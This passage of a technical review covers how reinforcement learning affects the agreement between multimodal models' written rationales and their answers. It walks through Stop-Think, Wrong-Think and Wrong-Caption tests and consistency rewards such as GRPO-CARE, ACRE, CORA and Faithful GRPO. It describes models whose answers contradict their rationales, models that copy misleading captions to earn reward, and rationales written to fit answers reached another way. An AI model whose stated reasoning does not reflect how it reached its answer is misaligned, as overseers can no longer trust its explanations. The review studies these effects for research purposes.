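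Tian and colleagues blame "visual forgetting", meaning that the model relies less on the image as its text grows. In a randomly chosen example, Vision-R1's attention to the image fell almost to nothing. When they reinserted the image at intervals, attention rose sharply and final accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. This supports their explanation, but such a modest gain can't show that forgetting caused the whole decline. They also trained a model with an extra reward for correctly judging statements about the image at points along the rationale, and it beat strong baselines by 2–4%.

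Long rationales can be worth writing if the training questions call for them. In *HopChain*, each question leads from one object in the image to the next and ends in a number, so an early mistake usually spoils the answer. Adding such questions to answer-only training improved two Qwen3.5 models on 20 of 24 benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues shortened the questions to a single step, the smaller model's average on five benchmarks fell from 70.4 to 64.3. The larger model gained most where its rationales were longest, by more than 50 points at the peak. These experiments compare different training data, not answers given with and without a rationale. They suggest that harder questions can make an answer-only reward a better check on intermediate steps, though the model could still do some of those steps without writing them down.

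### Removing the rationale

Zhao and colleagues at Apple tested five reasoning models, all trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Besides Vision-R1, these were Video-R1, which extends the method to video; SpaceR, which learns to map the layout of objects; VLAA-Thinker, which combines several rewards; and ViGoRL-Spatial, which ties reasoning steps to coordinates in the image. The main tests used five sets of questions on basic visual skills, such as counting the chairs in a room or judging which of two objects is closer to the camera.

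In the Stop-Think test, the model answered straight after a prefilled rationale of two empty sentences, to the effect that this should be the final answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with letting the model write its own rationale.

| Model | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench | Spatial-MM, objects | Spatial-MM, multi-hop | WhatsUp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | −1.40 | −1.28 | −0.13 | +6.15 | −0.09 |
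| Video-R1 | +0.28 | +0.32 | −0.51 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| Vision-R1 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −2.25 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| VLAA-Thinker | −1.18 | +0.49 | −0.26 | +1.30 | +0.57 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | +1.28 | +1.52 | +0.97 | +5.18 | +2.28 |

Accuracy rose in twelve cases, fell in twelve and stayed the same in one. ViGoRL-Spatial did better without its rationale on all five sets, even though its training was meant to anchor each step in the image. The two largest gains came on questions that require at least two steps, where one would expect a rationale to be most useful. That set has only about 310 questions, so a gain of six points is about 19 questions. On three more general benchmarks, the effects were larger, ranging from −6.4 to +4.2 points.

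The rationale did make the models' answer probabilities more concentrated. Without it, the entropy of the answer, which is zero when the model always gives the same one, rose in every case for which Zhao and colleagues report it. Vision-R1's entropy rose from almost exactly zero to between 0.01 and 0.10, though its answers were not much less accurate without the rationale.

### False beginnings and false captions

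In the Wrong-Think test, the model's rationale begins with a false statement, and the model has to continue from there. In the Wrong-Caption test, a false caption such as "This is an image with five chairs" comes before the question. Zhao and colleagues built these texts around a wrong answer, usually one picked at random from the options.

Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. Adding "but I think" after the false beginning, or "but I could be wrong" after the caption, restored some of the lost accuracy. The caption "This is an image" made little difference and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the models were responding to the content of the added text and not merely its presence. But a disclaimer after a correct caption lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models weren't checking captions carefully against the image. When the models were given the option "I'm not sure",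 accuracy mostly fell, and no model chose that option more than about 12% of the time on average in any test.

Some models answered correctly without correcting the false statement at the start of the rationale. In one photograph, yellow apples are at the bottom right. SpaceR's rationale began by falsely stating that they were at the top and kept to that claim through its conclusion, but SpaceR then answered "bottom right".

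Zhao and colleagues tested whether the probability a model gave the correct option on an ordinary prompt predicted whether it would still answer correctly when its rationale was given a false beginning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.945 for SpaceR, but only 0.637 for Vision-R1 and 0.611 for VLAA-Thinker. SpaceR's answer therefore seems to depend largely on the image and question, whatever the rationale says. In the other two models, a false beginning drove the probability of the correct option close to zero, so the text strongly influenced their answers.

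SpaceR relied on its rationale when it had to mark a described object's position with a box, although it did not do so on multiple-choice questions. A false statement about the position at the start of the rationale reduced the overlap with the correct box by 80%. The reduction was 22% for VLAA-Thinker and 11% for Vision-R1.

### Measuring consistency

Zhao and colleagues measured consistency by giving another language model, Qwen3-32B, the question, the rationale and the answer, and having it judge whether the rationale's final conclusion matched the answer. Reversals earlier in the rationale didn't count against it, and it didn't matter whether the answer was correct. For example, one model reasoned at length that a room had a single curtain and then chose the option for two. The judge marked the response inconsistent, although two was correct.

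Two other judge models gave similar verdicts, and all three agreed on 89–94% of responses, depending on the question set. Eight people also labelled 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial. Three people read each response, and they were unanimous on 554. The judge matched the majority verdict 91.8% of the time, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. The judge was more often too strict than too lenient, rejecting 41 responses that people considered consistent and accepting 8 that people rejected. People labelled 29% of the 600 responses inconsistent, but two thirds of the sample came from prompts with a false beginning.

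Many correct answers in the Wrong-Think test contradicted the rationale. The models least affected by false beginnings were also the least consistent, even on ordinary prompts. With false captions, roughly 10–15% of responses were correct but inconsistent; more often, the model described the image without mentioning the caption. Two models from a different family, InternVL3-8B and a spatial reasoning model built on it, had similar problems.

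In these tests, a model can be consistent but wrong if it accepts a false statement at the start of its rationale and answers accordingly. Ideally, the model would correct the statement in its rationale and then answer correctly. Vision-R1 occasionally did something like this, but on one question about a boat and some potted plants, its check consisted of quoting a description of the image that it had made up.

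### More consistent closed models

Zhao and colleagues gave similar tests to four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All four lost less accuracy than the open models and were much more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the hardest to mislead.

They still made mistakes, but the mistakes were often visible in their rationales. In one case, the caption for a photograph of four bananas gave the number as zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, noted the contradiction, treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle, and answered "0". A reader can see where the error arose in that rationale, which isn't possible in SpaceR's apples example.

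The closed models' results aren't fully comparable with those of the open models. Researchers can't insert text into a closed model's rationale, so Zhao and colleagues instructed the closed models to start from the false statement instead. They also left out responses that contained no answer. Closed models can also do hidden reasoning before they write the rationale that the judge reads. Their better consistency shows that the task is feasible, but not which part of their training is responsible.

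### Accuracy rises while consistency falls

Zhao and colleagues ran GRPO themselves and tested the model at intervals to see whether reinforcement learning made it inconsistent. Testing finished models can't show this, because they differ in their warm-up, data and rewards. The training started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without a warm-up on reasoning traces. The reward was 0.1 for a response in the right format and 1 if the answer was also correct. Each group had eight rollouts, and there was no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

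They compared three training sets. The first combined 32,000 spatial questions with 15,000 counting questions. The second added 2,100 geometry problems, which they hoped would reward careful reasoning. For the third, they also inserted captions or beginnings of rationales into 40% of the spatial and counting questions. Half of the inserted texts were true and half false, so that the model couldn't succeed by always trusting or always rejecting them.

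Accuracy generally rose during training, and the geometry problems raised it further on most question sets. The inserted texts made the model much harder to mislead with a false caption but helped less against false beginnings. Despite the geometry problems and inserted texts, consistency generally fell in all three runs, even on ordinary prompts, so a growing share of correct answers followed rationales that pointed to a different answer. The GRPO-CARE paper, which proposes rewarding agreement between rationale and answer, reports a related problem, with only 57.9% of responses consistent after ordinary GRPO.

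Results also varied widely with the random seed, which determines things like the order of the questions and the rollouts the model samples. Sometimes the seed affected results more than the choice of training set did, so any ranking of the three training sets is doubtful. The fall in consistency is better supported because it appeared with all three, but its size could well differ in another run.

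### Why the rationale can drift

The reward is part of the explanation. A correct answer earns 1 whether or not the rationale supports it, so the reward does not penalise inconsistency between the two. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had a weight of zero, so nothing else in the loss kept the rationales as they were.

The tests also show that these models can often answer correctly without a useful rationale. Accuracy barely changed in most of the Stop-Think comparisons, and SpaceR located the apples correctly after writing that they were somewhere else. When the answer doesn't depend on the rationale, every rationale has an average advantage of zero, so rewarding the answer doesn't train the model to correct a false one.

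A reward that does not depend on consistency could let consistency rise or fall, but in these runs it generally fell. The five rollouts suggest one reason. Once the model has written "he is not dressed formally", it can earn the reward only by answering "yes" and contradicting itself. Whenever the rationale is wrong but the model can still work out the answer from the image, GRPO reinforces the contradiction. GRPO could also reinforce better rationales, but that requires changing many words, while a contradiction may require changing only one.

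The arithmetic in the example is correct, but no one has shown that this process caused the decline in the trained models. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar conjecture, that reinforcement learning can reshape the rationale to earn reward while the model's decision depends on it only weakly. Researchers could test this by repeating Wrong-Think throughout training on models that differ only in their reward, and checking whether answers become less sensitive to the rationale as consistency falls.

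### Rewarding consistency alongside misleading text

The obvious remedy is to include consistency in the reward. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3 to judge each rollout during training and gave credit for a correct answer only if the rationale agreed with it. On the training set that included geometry but no inserted texts, accuracy and consistency stayed close together, and the model gave more answers that were both correct and consistent on ordinary prompts. But the model relied too heavily on misleading text, and the judge considerably increased the compute needed for training.

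Combining the consistency reward with the inserted true and false texts was meant to make the model both consistent and hard to mislead. Instead, training became unstable, and the model often copied the inserted text. In one example, it was asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, and was given a caption that falsely said celery sticks. It repeated the caption as its rationale and answered "celery sticks". A model trained on the same texts without the consistency reward wrote its own description of the scene and correctly answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both also answered "right" to a yes-or-no question about whether one person was standing to the right of another.

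Zhao and colleagues suspect that the consistency requirement made copying the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose, on questions with inserted text, a model that relies on the image answers correctly 60% of the time, and its rationale agrees with the answer in 80% of those cases. Suppose also that copying the inserted text gives the right answer 50% of the time, with a rationale that always agrees. If only the answer counts, using the image earns an average reward of 0.60, and copying earns 0.50. If the rationale must also agree, using the image earns only $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, while copying still earns 0.50. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. They conclude that the starting model couldn't reliably tell valid from invalid reasoning, and that neither the reward nor the misleading examples taught it to.

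## Rewards for agreement between rationale and answer

The consistency reward that Zhao and colleagues tried needs a judge model to read every rollout. Two designs from 2025 avoid the judge by feeding the finished rationale back to a model and checking which answer follows. GRPO-CARE measures the probability that a slowly changing copy of the model assigns to the original answer, while ACRE shuffles the options of a multiple-choice question and gets a second answer.

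### GRPO-CARE step by step

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on first-person videos of everyday tasks. The model gets the goal of the task, 16 frames and a final image of the current state, and chooses the next action from several options. The right option is what the person did next, and the wrong ones come from the same video. In one example, a model trained with plain GRPO reasoned that the next step was to move a golf ball to the tee, then answered "hit ball with club".

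For each question $x$, the policy writes a group of rollouts, each with a rationale $\tau_g$ and an answer $a_g$. GRPO-CARE first sets aside the wrong answers. For the rest, a reference model with parameters $\phi$ reads the video, the question and the rationale, and computes the average probability of the answer's $n$ tokens:

$$p_g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\phi\big(a_{g,t} \mid x, \tau_g, a_{g,1}, \dots, a_{g,t-1}\big)$$

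Values above 0.95 count as 0.95, which gives $\tilde{p}_g = \min(p_g, 0.95)$. With $\bar{p}$ for the average of $\tilde{p}_g$ over the correct rollouts, the total reward is

$$R_g = r_{\text{acc},g} + r_{\text{fmt},g} + 0.5\, r_{\text{acc},g}\,\mathbb{1}[\tilde{p}_g \ge \bar{p} - 0.01]$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. The third is the consistency bonus, which a correct rollout gets in full or not at all.

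The reference model starts as a copy of the policy. Every ten training steps, it moves slightly towards the current policy, whose parameters are $\theta$:

$$\phi \leftarrow 0.995\,\phi + 0.005\,\theta$$

After 1,000 steps, the starting parameters would still have a weight of about 61%.

The five rollouts about the formally dressed man show the effect. Suppose the reference model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 after the tie rationale and 0.40 after the T-shirt rationale. The average is 0.65, so only the tie rationale earns the bonus. The table leaves out the format reward, which is the same for all five.

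| Rationale and answer | Reward | Advantage in plain GRPO | Advantage with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie, so formal; "yes" | 1.5 | +1.22 | +1.58 |
| T-shirt, so not formal; "yes" | 1 | +1.22 | +0.79 |
| Tie, so formal; "no" | 0 | −0.82 | −0.79 |
| T-shirt, so not formal; "no" | 0 | −0.82 | −0.79 |
| Trainers, so not formal; "no" | 0 | −0.82 | −0.79 |

In plain GRPO, the tie and T-shirt sentences had the same net gain of about 0.4. With the bonus, the tie sentence gains 0.79 and the T-shirt sentence gains nothing. But the contradictory second rollout still has a positive advantage, so training makes "yes" more likely after "he is not dressed formally", though by less than before.

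The bonus lowers a contradictory rollout's advantage only when the group also contains a correct rollout with a better rationale. If the T-shirt rollout were the only correct one, it would match the average and earn the bonus, but GRPO's normalisation would cancel the effect, because a reward of 1.5 among four zeros produces the same advantages as a reward of 1.

### How much the bonus contributed

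Chen and colleagues also dropped GRPO's KL penalty, which holds the policy close to an earlier model. Rationales are usually much longer than answers, so most of the penalty falls on them. Chen and colleagues argued that this kept the model from exploring rationales that would lead coherently to its new answers.

Their benchmark, SEED-Bench-R1, has three levels. Level 1 uses kitchen videos from the same source as the training data, Level 2 has new kitchens, and Level 3 adds new settings and tasks from hobbies, recreation and work. GPT-4.1 judged whether each rationale sufficiently supported its answer.

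| Training | Level 1 accuracy | Level 2 accuracy | Level 3 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Probability itself as the bonus | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Reference model writes a new answer | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

The paper's headline gains of 24.5% in consistency and 6.7% in Level 3 accuracy are in percentage points. The relative increases are 42% and 14%.

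Removing the KL penalty accounts for 12.1 points of the 24.5-point gain in consistency and 4.6 points of the 6.7-point gain in accuracy. The bonus adds the other 12.4 and 2.1 points. In the runs by Zhao and colleagues, consistency fell without any KL penalty. The two results may be compatible, because Chen and colleagues compared finished models. Consistency may have fallen during both of their runs, but less in the one without the penalty. The two teams also used different tasks.

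In the fourth row of the table, the reference model writes its own answer after the rationale, and the bonus depends on whether that answer is correct. Training with this bonus produced the most consistent model but lowered accuracy, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the randomness of sampling a new answer.

Another team found a smaller effect when it tested GRPO-CARE on text-only mathematics. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) reimplemented the method with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, which averaged 50.1% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for GRPO. They also had people read solutions to 100 problems that all the models in the comparison had answered correctly, without knowing which model wrote each one. The readers found unresolved errors or insufficient support in 27 of GRPO-CARE's solutions and 32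 of GRPO's, a difference too small to put much weight on. The published version of the GRPO-CARE paper, by Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), however, reports that the benefits carry over to language-only reasoning.

### What a separate reference model changes

S3C also scores a rationale by the answer probability it produces, but it uses the model being trained as the scorer, so the model could end up rewarding itself for a meaningless phrase. In GRPO-CARE, the phrase must also raise the answer probability under the reference model, which follows the policy's changes only slowly. This delays rewards for meaningless phrases but doesn't rule them out. A frozen scorer like Rainier's would be stricter, although it might judge rationales badly once the policy's writing had changed a lot. In *Prioritizing the Best*, Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) raise the same concern about reference models in general,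 saying that their signal becomes less reliable as the policy drifts. Chen and colleagues' slow updates to the reference model are meant to limit this problem.

S3C and GRPO-CARE also use different baselines. S3C subtracts the answer's probability without a rationale, while GRPO-CARE compares correct rollouts for the same question with each other. Subtracting that probability in GRPO-CARE wouldn't change the rollouts' order, because it would be the same for all of them. But S3C's baseline shows when every rationale in a group makes the right answer less likely. GRPO-CARE always gives at least one correct rollout the bonus, even in that case.

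Leakage remains possible. If the whole rationale is "the answer is yes", the reference model might give "yes" a probability of 0.98, which the cap reduces to 0.95. Compared with a tie rationale at 0.90, the threshold would be 0.915, so the empty rationale would get the bonus instead of the informative one.

The reference model also sees the video. If it can answer without the rationale, it may give the correct answer a probability above 0.95 even after a contradictory rationale. Once every correct rollout in a group reaches the cap, they all earn the bonus, and those with contradictory rationales are not penalized.

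### ACRE and option shuffling

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, were concerned about correct rationales with wrong answers and wrong rationales with correct answers. On MMVU, a set of video questions that require specialist knowledge, the first kind made up 18.4% of Video-R1's responses and the second 2.5%. Plain GRPO penalises the sound reasoning in the first kind and reinforces the faulty reasoning in the second.

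Their method, ACRE, has the model write a rationale and an answer as usual. It then shuffles the options, keeps the image or video and the rationale, and has the model answer again. The two answers agree if they pick the same content, whatever its letter. ACRE adds one of four amounts to the ordinary reward:

| First and second answers | Added reward |
|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 1 |
| Disagree, one right | 0.9 |
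| Agree, both wrong | 0.3 |
| Disagree, both wrong | 0 |

Suppose the question is what the man has around his neck, and the options are (A) a scarf, (B) a tie, (C) a lanyard and (D) nothing. The model writes that a strip of patterned cloth hangs from a knot at his collar. After shuffling, the options are (A) a tie, (B) nothing, (C) a scarf and (D) a lanyard. The totals below include a reward of 1 for a correct first answer and leave out the other rewards.

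| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| B, tie | A, tie | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B, tie | B, nothing | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| C, lanyard | A, tie | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| C, lanyard | D, lanyard | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |
| C, lanyard | C, scarf | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A model that sticks to the letter B loses only 0.1 in reward. The scheme matters much more when the first answer is wrong and the second is right. That rollout receives a reward of 0.9, so GRPO is less likely to penalize a good rationale for a mistake at the end.

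Huang and colleagues measured consistency in two ways. The CoT and Answer Consistency Rate (CACR) is the share of responses in which GPT-4o-mini classifies the answer as matching the rationale. The Option Shuffling Consistency Rate (OSCR) is the share in which the model picks the same content after the answer options are shuffled. All three models below had the same warm-up on reasoning traces.

| Training | CACR, MathVista | CACR, MMVU | OSCR, TempCompass | OSCR, MMVU | OSCR, VideoMME |
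|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 85.2 | 82.3 | 5.9 | 31.4 | 12.5 |
| Warm-up and GRPO | 81.3 | 79.7 | 10.4 | 49.8 | 25.6 |
| Warm-up and ACRE | 87.5 | 82.8 | 17.3 | 74.6 | 29.6 |

GRPO lowered CACR, while ACRE raised it above its original level. Human experts who read 50 responses from each of the two CACR benchmarks also rated ACRE above GRPO. The difference was only four responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

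OSCR is harder to interpret. The lowest values are well below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Huang and colleagues attribute this to rationales that end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)", after which the model picks C again even though C now stands for a different option. But a model that does this is following its rationale. A model that ignored its rationale and recognised the tie in the picture would pick the tie both times and score 100%. So although OSCR is a good test of whether a model depends on option letters, it is a poor test of whether the model's answer depends on its reasoning.

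Average accuracy rose from 61.5% with GRPO to 63.7% with ACRE on three sets of video questions, and from 58.3% to 59.8% on two sets of mathematics questions. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy rose from 60.8% to 65.6%, while accuracy on VideoMME changed by only 0.3 percentage points. In a run on video questions alone, generating the second answer raised training time by 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

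Agreement probably did not produce most of the MMVU gain. When Huang and colleagues raised the reward for one right answer from 0.9 to 1, agreement added to the reward only when both answers were wrong. Accuracy on MMVU was still 64.5%, 3.7 points above GRPO. Giving a rationale a second chance to lead to the right answer may have mattered more than requiring the two answers to match. Huang and colleagues also compared reward settings on MMVU itself, so the best figure is probably slightly too high.

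### Rewarding agreement whether or not the answer is right

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORA* that option shuffling only works for multiple-choice questions. An earlier method, *TACO* (2025), requires the correct answer, against which it checks both the rationale and the model's answer. CORA instead trains a small text classifier to estimate the probability that a rationale supports its answer. The classifier was trained on about 90,000 responses labelled by GPT-5, and it agrees with those labels 97% of the time on visual puzzles but only 81% on mathematics. It does not take the image as input, and a wrong answer can receive as much consistency reward as a right one.

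Cao and colleagues found that simply adding this reward to the others let it take over. Late in training, the rollouts for a question are often all right or all wrong, so only their consistency scores differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. CORA therefore normalises the task reward and the consistency reward separately:

$$A_i = \alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{task},i} - \mu_{\text{task}}}{\sigma_{\text{task}}} + \beta\,\frac{r_{\text{cons},i} - \mu_{\text{cons}}}{\sigma_{\text{cons}}}$$

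Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05 or 0.5, depending on the task. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of inconsistent responses, both in per cent.

| Training | CVBench (spatial questions) | MathVista | PuzzleVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.8 / 8.1 | 67.9 / 9.9 | 76.1 / 16.3 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 76.1 / 1.2 | 68.1 / 0.5 | 75.3 / 0.6 |
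| CORA | 78.2 / 7.4 | 69.3 / 6.5 | 76.6 / 3.4 |

Adding the rewards directly almost eliminated inconsistency but lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. Replacing the classifier with a stronger judge, GPT-4o-mini, reduced inconsistency on CVBench to 6.0%, but accuracy still fell to 75.3%, and 22.1% of responses were consistent but wrong, compared with 19.0% for CORA.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model's accuracy on PuzzleVQA rose from 51.1% to 63.4% with CORA, while 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent. Accuracy can therefore improve without greater consistency, although they suggest that greater consistency leads to better answers.

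Other recent rewards check agreement in different ways:

- Jia and colleagues have a text-only judge rank the correct rollouts for each question. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent was 54.7%, compared with 47.4% for an answer-only reward.
- *Beyond the Eye* (2026) includes a yes-or-no verdict from a judge model as one of several rewards.
- *See, Measure, and Reason* (2026) has a model report counts from pathology images, and a program checks whether its answer follows from them. No judge is necessary, though wrong counts can still agree with a wrong answer.
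- Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, alter the image and resample from a shortened rationale, then give less weight to rollouts whose answers are unstable.

### Consistent rationales that are false or made to fit

If the model writes "he is wearing a top hat, so he is dressed formally" about the man in the tie and answers "yes", the answer is right and follows from the rationale. A consistency judge would therefore approve, even though there is no hat. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Faithful GRPO* that their text-only consistency judge passes such rationales, and add separate rewards for grounding. When scoring rollouts one at a time, Jia and colleagues told their judge not to count a claim as an error if it could plausibly come from the image.

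Chen and colleagues partly address the problem by giving the bonus only for correct answers, so a model can't earn it with a wrong answer that follows from misreading the video, but this doesn't resolve the top hat example. They also suggest that rewarding consistency indirectly encourages answers that match what the model sees, citing a model trained on Video-R1's data that equalled or beat Video-R1 on five of six video benchmarks. Those benchmarks score answers, so they don't measure whether the rationales describe the videos correctly. In medical VQA, *Act as you think* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding internal consistency worked better than having a judge assess whether the reasoning was correct, but its reward also covers grounding.

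A rationale can also be true and consistent with the answer but irrelevant to how the model reached it. A model that answers "yes" because of the chandeliers can earn all of these rewards by learning to mention the tie. Training can remove a mismatch by making the answer follow the rationale or by making the rationale fit the answer, and both changes earn the same reward.

Cao and colleagues' results suggest that CORA changed the rationales more than the answers. After plain GRPO, when a rationale and its answer disagreed, the answer was more often the correct one. On PuzzleVQA, CORA cut correct but inconsistent responses from 12.9% to 2.9% and raised correct, consistent ones from 62.6% to 73.6%, while overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. If the answers had changed to match the faulty rationales, accuracy should have fallen. The new rationales may be better reasoning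 that the answers now depend on, or better justifications for answers the model would have given anyway.

Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that the answer depends on the rationale. On one video question, the ACRE-trained model attended more to the options and to its own rationale when answering than the GRPO-trained model did. A single example is weak support, and attention to a rationale doesn't show that a different rationale would have changed the answer. ACRE's shuffling of the options can't show this either, because the rationale stays fixed.

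## Rewards for describing the image correctly

A consistency reward can't penalise a rationale for mentioning a top hat that isn't in the image, because that requires checking the rationale against the image. Kancheti and colleagues' method, Faithful GRPO, combines such checks with a consistency reward. Despite the method's name, none of its rewards measure whether the rationale reflects what produced the answer.

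### What Faithful GRPO scores

Kancheti and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the warm-up, they trained it to imitate about 45,000 reasoning traces from a larger model. These traces include coordinates for boxes around the image regions they describe. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 49,000 multiple-choice questions, mainly spatial ones, with five rollouts per question. Half of the ordinary task reward is for a correct answer and half is for the correct format. Three further rewards score the rationale.

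A judge model assigns the consistency reward, $R_C$, based on the question, the rationale and the answer, without the image. The reward is 1 if the rationale's conclusion matches the answer and 0 otherwise.

The semantic grounding reward, $R_S$, scores the rationale one sentence at a time. A program first drops sentences that make no claim about the image, such as those beginning "Let me". A multimodal judge then receives the image, the question and the rationale so far, and labels each remaining sentence correct, incorrect or skip. $R_S$ is the fraction of unskipped sentences labeled correct. Suppose a rationale has four sentences: the man is standing in a room, his jacket is dark, he is wearing a top hat, and he is therefore dressed formally. The first two are correct, the third is incorrect and the judge skips the fourth, so $R_S = 2/3$.

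The spatial grounding reward, $R_G$, applies only to training questions that come with annotated boxes. An algorithm pairs the $N$ boxes in the rationale with the $M$ annotated ones so that they match as well as possible overall:

$$R_G = \frac{1}{\max(N, M)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \text{CIoU}(\hat{b}, b)$$

CIoU divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, then subtracts penalties if their centres are far apart or their proportions differ. If there is one annotated box and the model draws one box that scores 0.8 and another that matches nothing, the reward is $0.8/2 = 0.4$, so drawing extra boxes that match nothing lowers the reward.

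$R_C$ and $R_S$ count only for rollouts with the right answer. Otherwise the model could be rewarded for writing "he is not wearing a hat, so he is not dressed formally" and wrongly answering "no". This response would satisfy both judges because the description is true and the answer follows from the rationale.

### Constraints instead of fixed weights

Kancheti and colleagues treat the three scores as minimum standards. Training maximises the task reward subject to

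$$\mathbb{E}[R_C] \ge 0.95, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_S] \ge 0.95, \qquad \mathbb{E}[R_G] \ge 0.70$$

(The paper's list of settings gives 0.65 for the last threshold.) A standard way to solve such problems is to give each constraint $k$ a multiplier $\lambda_k$, a weight that grows while the model misses the threshold $\tau_k$ and shrinks while the model meets it. The combined objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}] + \sum_{k} \lambda_k\big(\mathbb{E}[R_k] - \tau_k\big)$$

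After each batch, the multipliers change according to the average score $\bar{c}_k$ over the rollouts that count:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda_k + 0.05\,(\tau_k - \bar{c}_k),\ 0,\ 5\big)$$

All three start at 1. Suppose a batch has 640 rollouts, 400 of them with the right answer, and the judge finds 304 of those 400 consistent. Then $\bar{c}_C = 0.76$, and the new multiplier is

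$$\lambda_C = 1 + 0.05 \times (0.95 - 0.76) = 1.0095$$

One batch like this changes the multiplier little, but a hundred would raise it to 1.95. The multiplier falls much more slowly. Even if every correct rollout were consistent, it would drop by only $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$ per batch, so reversing that increase would take 380 batches.

Like CORA, Faithful GRPO normalises each signal separately within the group of rollouts and then adds the advantages:

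$$A_i = A_{\text{task},i} + \lambda_C A_{C,i} + \lambda_S A_{S,i} + \lambda_G A_{G,i}$$

The table applies this to the five rollouts about the formally dressed man. It leaves out the grounding terms and assumes that rollouts with wrong answers score 0 for consistency.

| Rationale and answer | Task advantage | Consistency advantage | Total if $\lambda_C = 1$ | Total if $\lambda_C = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
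| Tie, so formal; "yes" | +1.22 | +2.00 | +3.22 | +7.22 |
| T-shirt, so not formal; "yes" | +1.22 | −0.50 | +0.72 | −0.28 |
| Each of the three answering "no" | −0.82 | −0.50 | −1.32 | −2.32 |

The contradictory second rollout kept a positive advantage with GRPO-CARE's bonus. Here its advantage becomes negative once $\lambda_C$ exceeds about 2.45, so persistent inconsistency can eventually outweigh a correct answer.

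Separate normalisation helps because it puts the grounding scores and the reward for the right answer on a similar scale. Grounding scores might differ by only 0.1 within a group, and if the two were simply added, the larger differences in the answer reward would outweigh those in grounding. Kancheti and colleagues give a different reason, that a score shared by all five rollouts cancels when GRPO subtracts the average, but such a score cancels under separate normalisation too.

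### Accuracy and consistency on seven benchmarks

The evaluation used about 6,300 questions from seven spatial benchmarks. The untrained model in the table answered without writing a rationale, which gave it better results than writing one.

| Benchmark | Untrained model | Plain GRPO | Faithful GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 2D | 77.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 83.8 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
| MindCube | 35.1 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
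| MMVP | 75.8 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| OmniSpatial | 45.2 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 69.0 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| SAT-Real | 63.1 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| Average | 64.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |

Faithful GRPO beat plain GRPO on five of the seven benchmarks. More than half of the average gain came from MindCube, which asks about scenes shown from several viewpoints. The untrained model still scored higher than both trained models on three benchmarks. The average for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters rose from 61.3% to 62.4%.

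The training curves show a much larger difference in the rationales. Both methods started from the same warmed-up model, which had an accuracy of 57.7% and contradicted itself in 7.4% of responses. Over 1,000 steps, plain GRPO raised accuracy to 65.1%, while inconsistency climbed to 26.1%. Faithful GRPO kept inconsistency near or below its starting level throughout and finished at 67.2% accuracy and 1.7% inconsistency. (The paper's abstract gives plain GRPO's inconsistency as 24.5%, but the body gives 26.1%, which is the figure used here.)

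Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy rose while consistency fell in runs without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kancheti and colleagues kept a small penalty and found the same pattern, so the missing penalty can't fully explain it.

Faithful GRPO also improved grounding. GPT-5.4, which judged the evaluation, accepted 86.0% of visual claims after Faithful GRPO, compared with 72.7% after plain GRPO. On MindCube the rate rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, though the judge still rejected about two in five claims. TreeVGR, an earlier model trained to locate its evidence with bounding boxes, reached 81.9% on average but contradicted itself in 26.0% of responses, so a model can evidently learn to describe images fairly well without learning to draw the matching conclusion.

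### Adding, multiplying or constraining

Kancheti and colleagues also tried combining the scores into a single reward before normalising. With $R_{\text{acc}}$ for a right answer and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ for the right format, the additive and multiplicative versions were

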